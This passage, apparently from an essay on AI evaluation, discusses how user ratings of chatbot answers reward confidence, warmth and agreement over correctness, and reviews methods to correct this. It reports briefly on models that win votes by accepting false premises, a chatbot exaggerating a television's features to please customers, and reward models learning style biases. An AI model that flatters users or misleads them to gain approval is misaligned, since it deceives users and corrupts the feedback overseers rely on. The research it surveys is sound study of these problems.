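Chen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that comparisons solve the problem of expectations, because they found that people became harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs often compared in both years, it rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

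Chen and colleagues also found the rise among visitors they could follow over time, so it didn't come only from new, stricter voters. However, they identified visitors by internet address, which several people can share. They controlled for the prompts' language and several measures of difficulty but had no access to the prompts themselves, so some of the rise may still reflect harder questions. Some may also come from people noticing more flaws rather than expecting more.

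This pattern fits Oliver's theory. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly. Chen and colleagues measured the drift on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Arena now anchors its agent scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a score doesn't fall just because other models improve.

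A voter's leniency also cancels out when they compare two responses, but a vote for A doesn't show whether A was good. The "both are bad" button provides some of that information, although what people consider bad changes as their standards rise.

People comparing answers from two anonymous models still prefer the one that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's visitors did so even for invalid claims about morals or relationships. A comparison also can't expose a mistake that both answers share. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge nonsensical premises. Among more than 80 models, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. If a visitor asks a question based on a false premise and both models accept it, the visitor will probably vote for the more convincing answer, and that model will gain points.

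## Ways of separating quality from satisfaction

Even when people compare two anonymous answers, they may prefer the one that sounds more confident or takes their side. A developer can estimate the size of this effect by comparing ratings with another measure, and can then collect better ratings or correct the existing ones. All of these methods cost more than a thumbs button, and most need some answers whose quality someone has checked independently.

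### Experiments and regressions

An experiment with four versions of each answer would give the clearest result. Researchers take a correct answer, make a copy with one planted error, and write each one in a plain style and a warm style. Each rater sees one version. The table shows invented average ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Wrong | 3.7 | 4.1 |

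Here warmth adds 0.4 points and correctness only 0.2, so the warm, wrong answer scores higher than the plain, correct one. Unlike separate experiments on tone and on errors, this design would also show whether warmth makes people less careful, because correctness would then raise ratings less in the warm column. Researchers could start from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' answers with planted errors and show users warm and plain versions of each.

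It is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to check for such changes when testing reward models. GPT-4o rewrites the worse of two responses to add one suspected bias. A judge then reads the pair in random order and checks that the other response is still better and that only the rewrite contains the bias. Between 528 and 811 pairs passed for each of three reward models. The same procedure would work with human raters, but if the judge misses a change in quality, researchers will mistake the effect of that change for an effect of style.

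A regression is cheaper because it can use ratings that a company already has:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × length + β₃ × warmth + β₄ × agreement + error

β₁ estimates how much the rating rises with correctness when the other features stay the same. Style control on the public leaderboards is similar but has no term for correctness, which someone would have to measure for a sample of answers.

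The estimate is causal only if the regression includes everything that affects both correctness and the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the user's expertise as an example of a factor that developers usually can't observe. Suppose experts write more precise prompts and so get better answers, but also rate more strictly. The regression will then underestimate how much any one person rewards correctness. Errors in the measure of correctness also push β₁ towards zero, and the regression then attributes part of the effect of correctness to whatever accompanies correct answers, such as length.

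### Several traits measured in several ways

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a developer treats users' helpfulness ratings as a measure of correctness. The developer could test this by having users rate answers for helpfulness and friendliness, checking the answers against an answer key, and having trained coders count friendly phrases. The correlations below are invented.

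| | Users' helpfulness rating | Users' friendliness rating | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' friendliness rating | 0.60 | | |
| Answer key | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Coders' count of friendly phrases | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to assessments of physical strain at work, sets out the criteria. Two measures of the same trait should correlate, and the 0.30 between helpfulness ratings and the answer key meets this criterion. That correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured in different ways, but it is lower than the 0.40 between helpfulness ratings and the coders' count. It should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured in the same way too, but that is 0.60. So the helpfulness rating reflects how friendly an answer is more than whether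 it is correct.

Users' general impression of an answer probably affects how they rate both its friendliness and its accuracy, which psychologists call a halo effect. Accurate ratings of the two traits would also correlate if friendly answers were usually the correct ones, but the 0.05 in the bottom row rules this out, because friendly answers here are hardly ever more accurate than others. Even careful raters' scores for different traits correlate somewhat, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares the halo in AI systems' essay scores with that of trained human raters.

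These numbers show that the rating is a poor measure of correctness. It may still be a good measure of helpfulness, since people can reasonably find a friendly answer more helpful. Testing that would require a separate measure of helpfulness, such as whether users finished their task.

Random noise in the ratings also lowers correlations, so researchers should have people rate the same answers twice to measure it. If the two sets of helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.7 and the answer key has no errors, the observed correlation of 0.30 would be 0.30 / √0.7, or 0.36, without noise. Researchers also need enough answers. With 100, the observed correlation has a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, too wide to distinguish 0.30 from 0.40.

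Many measures pass the first criterion but fail the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to AI models that simulate users with particular personalities. Of 360 tests, 99% showed a significant correlation between two measures of the same trait, but only 68% met all three criteria. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to tell apart. Helpfulness and correctness may be similarly hard to separate.

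The method works only if the measures have different faults. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main check on models' behaviour because AI judges might share the models' biases.

### Asking better questions

The simplest method is to ask about correctness, usefulness and liking separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset, NVIDIA had people score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity, so these annotators didn't simply reward long answers. But the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first dataset.

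The correlation was so high that the second question added little information. Perhaps the annotators cared a lot about correctness, or perhaps they based both scores on one overall impression. The wording may also have contributed. The 2023 guidelines define a correct response as one that has no mistakes and covers everything the user asked for, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses marks for correctness. The questions "Does this contain anything false?" and "Did this do what you asked?" would overlap less.

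Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, also found that raters' answers to separate questions were all correlated. They asked Americans whether they approved of an AI's answer about politics, and whether the answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. Earlier research found similar correlations among people's opinions of a newspaper's accuracy, fairness and completeness.

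Yet the questions weren't interchangeable. Participants' approval was almost 10% lower on average when they read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their own side, but their agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower. A developer who looked only at the correlations might have dropped the fairness question as redundant. A better way to test whether two questions measure different things is to vary the AI's answers and see which ratings change.

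Developers can also ask people to explain their ratings. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a form for rating AI summaries of search results from 1 to 5. People who give a 4 or 5 see a list of reasons for being satisfied, and those who give a lower score see reasons for being dissatisfied, so the developer also learns why people liked a summary. But people don't always know what influenced them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about 49% of annotators' explanations for their choices contained words related to correctness, 50% words related to coherence and 31% words related to length. An annotator who was persuaded by a confident tone would probably also have called the response accurate.

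Specific comments are easier to check than reasons picked from a list. If a user writes that the second paragraph gives the wrong deadline, the developer can look up the deadline. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more specific comments from users. Twenty people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a similar chatbot that let them comment on particular passages, compare versions side by side and open a panel with clarifying questions from the model.

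| Users' feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Stated what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85%, not a significant difference |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The extra detail took effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They weren't noticeably happier with the resulting texts, and nobody independently measured the quality of those texts. The participants had volunteered for a study, so ordinary users may be less willing to make the effort. More detailed feedback also can't reveal errors that the user hasn't noticed.

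### Helping raters check

A developer can help raters find errors or hire people who can already find them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach at Google DeepMind. Paid online raters with no special training in fact-checking judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged the same sentences. The researchers also tried combining the two, using the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

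| Who judged the sentences | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters for the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The raters improved when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

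Some of the gain in the last row may come from practice. Many raters took part in several rounds, and in a later round the combination reached 90.3% without giving raters any help. By then the evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence reduced it. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its tools still help raters.

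Tools can also change the ratings. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) found that people gave answers lower scores when they had assistance, presumably because they noticed more problems. This is consistent with unaided ratings being too high because raters miss errors.

Checking answers this way is slow. Unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' first round judged about 25 sentences an hour, and the researchers used 5.5 ratings per sentence, so each sentence took roughly 13 minutes of work. At that rate, a ten-sentence answer takes over two hours of work. Developers could check a sample of answers this way and use the results to test faster rating methods.

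### Rating again after the result

When people rate advice before acting on it, they are partly predicting how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can influence this prediction, for instance by exaggerating a television's features, but can't change how well the television works. Customers were better off with a chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight. The researchers used an AI model to simulate the customer's decision and what followed, so training didn't have to wait for real purchases. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot still can't change how well the simulated television works.

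An easier method is to tell raters to think ahead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters score answers on six statements and then rank them twice, with an instruction to imagine the person following the advice for several months. This should make raters think more about consequences, but they still have to predict them, and a persuasive answer could distort their predictions.

Real follow-up ratings are also imperfect measures of quality. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to lower the rating. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, though this should average out over many users. The larger practical problem is that few users rate anything even once. A company would learn more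 by following up with a random sample of users and trying hard to get replies than by giving everyone a delayed thumbs button.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and try to stop the reward model from learning their biases. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines the aim as follows:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

T(z) is the prompt and response as they would be if an irrelevant feature, such as length, had the value z. A debiased reward model r gives T(z) the same score for every z.

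*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both. An AI model writes pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant attribute, which trains the reward model to detect that attribute. The researchers also pair two answers with a question that neither addresses and label the result a tie, which trains the reward model not to score an answer higher for polished style alone.

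Correcting for one bias can make a reward model worse at something else. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two older corrections for length helped when the better response was shorter, but often hurt when it was longer. The paper's own method, which alters the activity of particular neurons during scoring, reduced the biases towards length, exclamation marks and overlapping wording without lowering overall accuracy. But its correction for paragraphs reduced accuracy on the cases it was meant to improve.

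Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed how much each pair of responses counted in training, according to its measured effect on test results. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the part of a benchmark where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Overall accuracy on the benchmark stayed about the same, so accuracy must have fallen elsewhere, probably where the right answer had the more attractive style. The change also made the model worse on some safety questions, and the researchers traced this decline to a small group of training pairs. The weights calculated for one model also worked for a smaller and a larger model in the same family, so a developer might not have to recalculate them for each model.

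Low sensitivity to style doesn't prove that a reward model measures quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average score for mathematical answers hardly varied with their length. That is desirable if the longer answers were padded, but not if they were better. The choice of test also matters. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one benchmark where style conflicts with correctness and another where style conflicts with people's votes. A reward model could do well on the second by predicting votes accurately, even when the voters were wrong.

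Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. Training a reward model to ignore agreement with the user completely, for example, would be as much of a mistake as training it to always reward agreement. Correcting for style also can't supply knowledge that the raters lacked. If tenants can't tell which of two equally plain legal answers is right, a reward model can't learn anything about the law from their choices.

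### When outside measures are wrong

All these methods trust some outside measure more than the user, but outside measures have faults too. The "correct" verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study came from other people, chosen for the quality of their work. Experts also disagree with each other. AI judges are cheaper than experts but can consistently give higher scores than people do. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges scored helpfulness 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. A developer can subtract a constant difference like this, but not random errors. The difference may also depend on whose answers the judge is scoring, since in the climate study GPT-4 rated OpenAI's models higher than people did.

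Answer keys are more reliable but cover few requests. Nobody can write one for a condolence letter or a choice between two jobs. A developer that relied only on answer keys would make its model better at exam questions but learn little about how it handles other requests.

Overriding users can also be paternalistic. Someone who wants sympathy after a quarrel may get a lecture about the other person's point of view. Jain and colleagues, who want humans to keep overseeing AI, write that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about people's preferences. A company that claims to know better than its users may also be serving its own interests.

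This objection is strong when the issue is how well an answer suits the user, but weak when the answer is factually wrong. The person who asked about the bus refund wanted the money, so correcting the answer serves their goal even if they liked the wrong answer better. One way to check whether the objection applies is to ask if the user would accept the correction after learning the facts. In Liang and colleagues' study, most shoppers who bought on the misleading chatbot's advice regretted it. Delayed ratings are the least paternalistic of the repairs because the user still makes the judgement, with more information.

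Later effects are harder to judge. A user may know that a companion chatbot leaves them less time for friends and still prefer it. The developer can explain the risk or offer a different setting, but if the user understands the risk and still wants the chatbot, calling their rating mistaken would be a judgement about how they should live.

### When approval is part of quality

For some tasks, people's approval is part of what makes an answer good. Stray and colleagues argue that this is true of answering political questions neutrally. There is no answer key for whether abortion should be legal, and they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. They define the most neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". First, they discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, they choose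 the answer with the smallest difference between the two sides' average approval.

In a test of this, 7,434 Americans each rated answers on four of 20 divisive issues. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer, written by GPT-5.4 | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
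| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A company that trained a model on each user's own ratings would teach it to tell conservatives and liberals what they already believe. Stray and colleagues' rule, applied to the same ratings, ranked the balanced answer best on 60% of the issues. Flattering one side doesn't help because it lowers the other side's approval.

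The balanced answer reduced approval only slightly on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion. The drop may also be larger in ordinary use, where people ask their own questions instead of reading answers to other people's Reddit posts.

Equal approval is a worse standard for questions of fact than for questions of values. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would make answers more accurate, but they haven't tested this. The check would fail if both sides believed the same falsehood, because neither would object.

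Someone must also decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest representing any view that enough people hold, with exceptions such as incitement to violence. They acknowledge that treating two sides equally can favour the more powerful one, but they think giving a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's often works against this.

Approval is therefore most plausibly part of quality when an answer is meant to be acceptable to certain people, those people can see what they are approving, and no fact could show them to be wrong. A wedding toast meets these conditions, and so does a summary of a dispute that both parties have to accept. An explanation of the refund rules doesn't, because it can be wrong even if every passenger approves of it.
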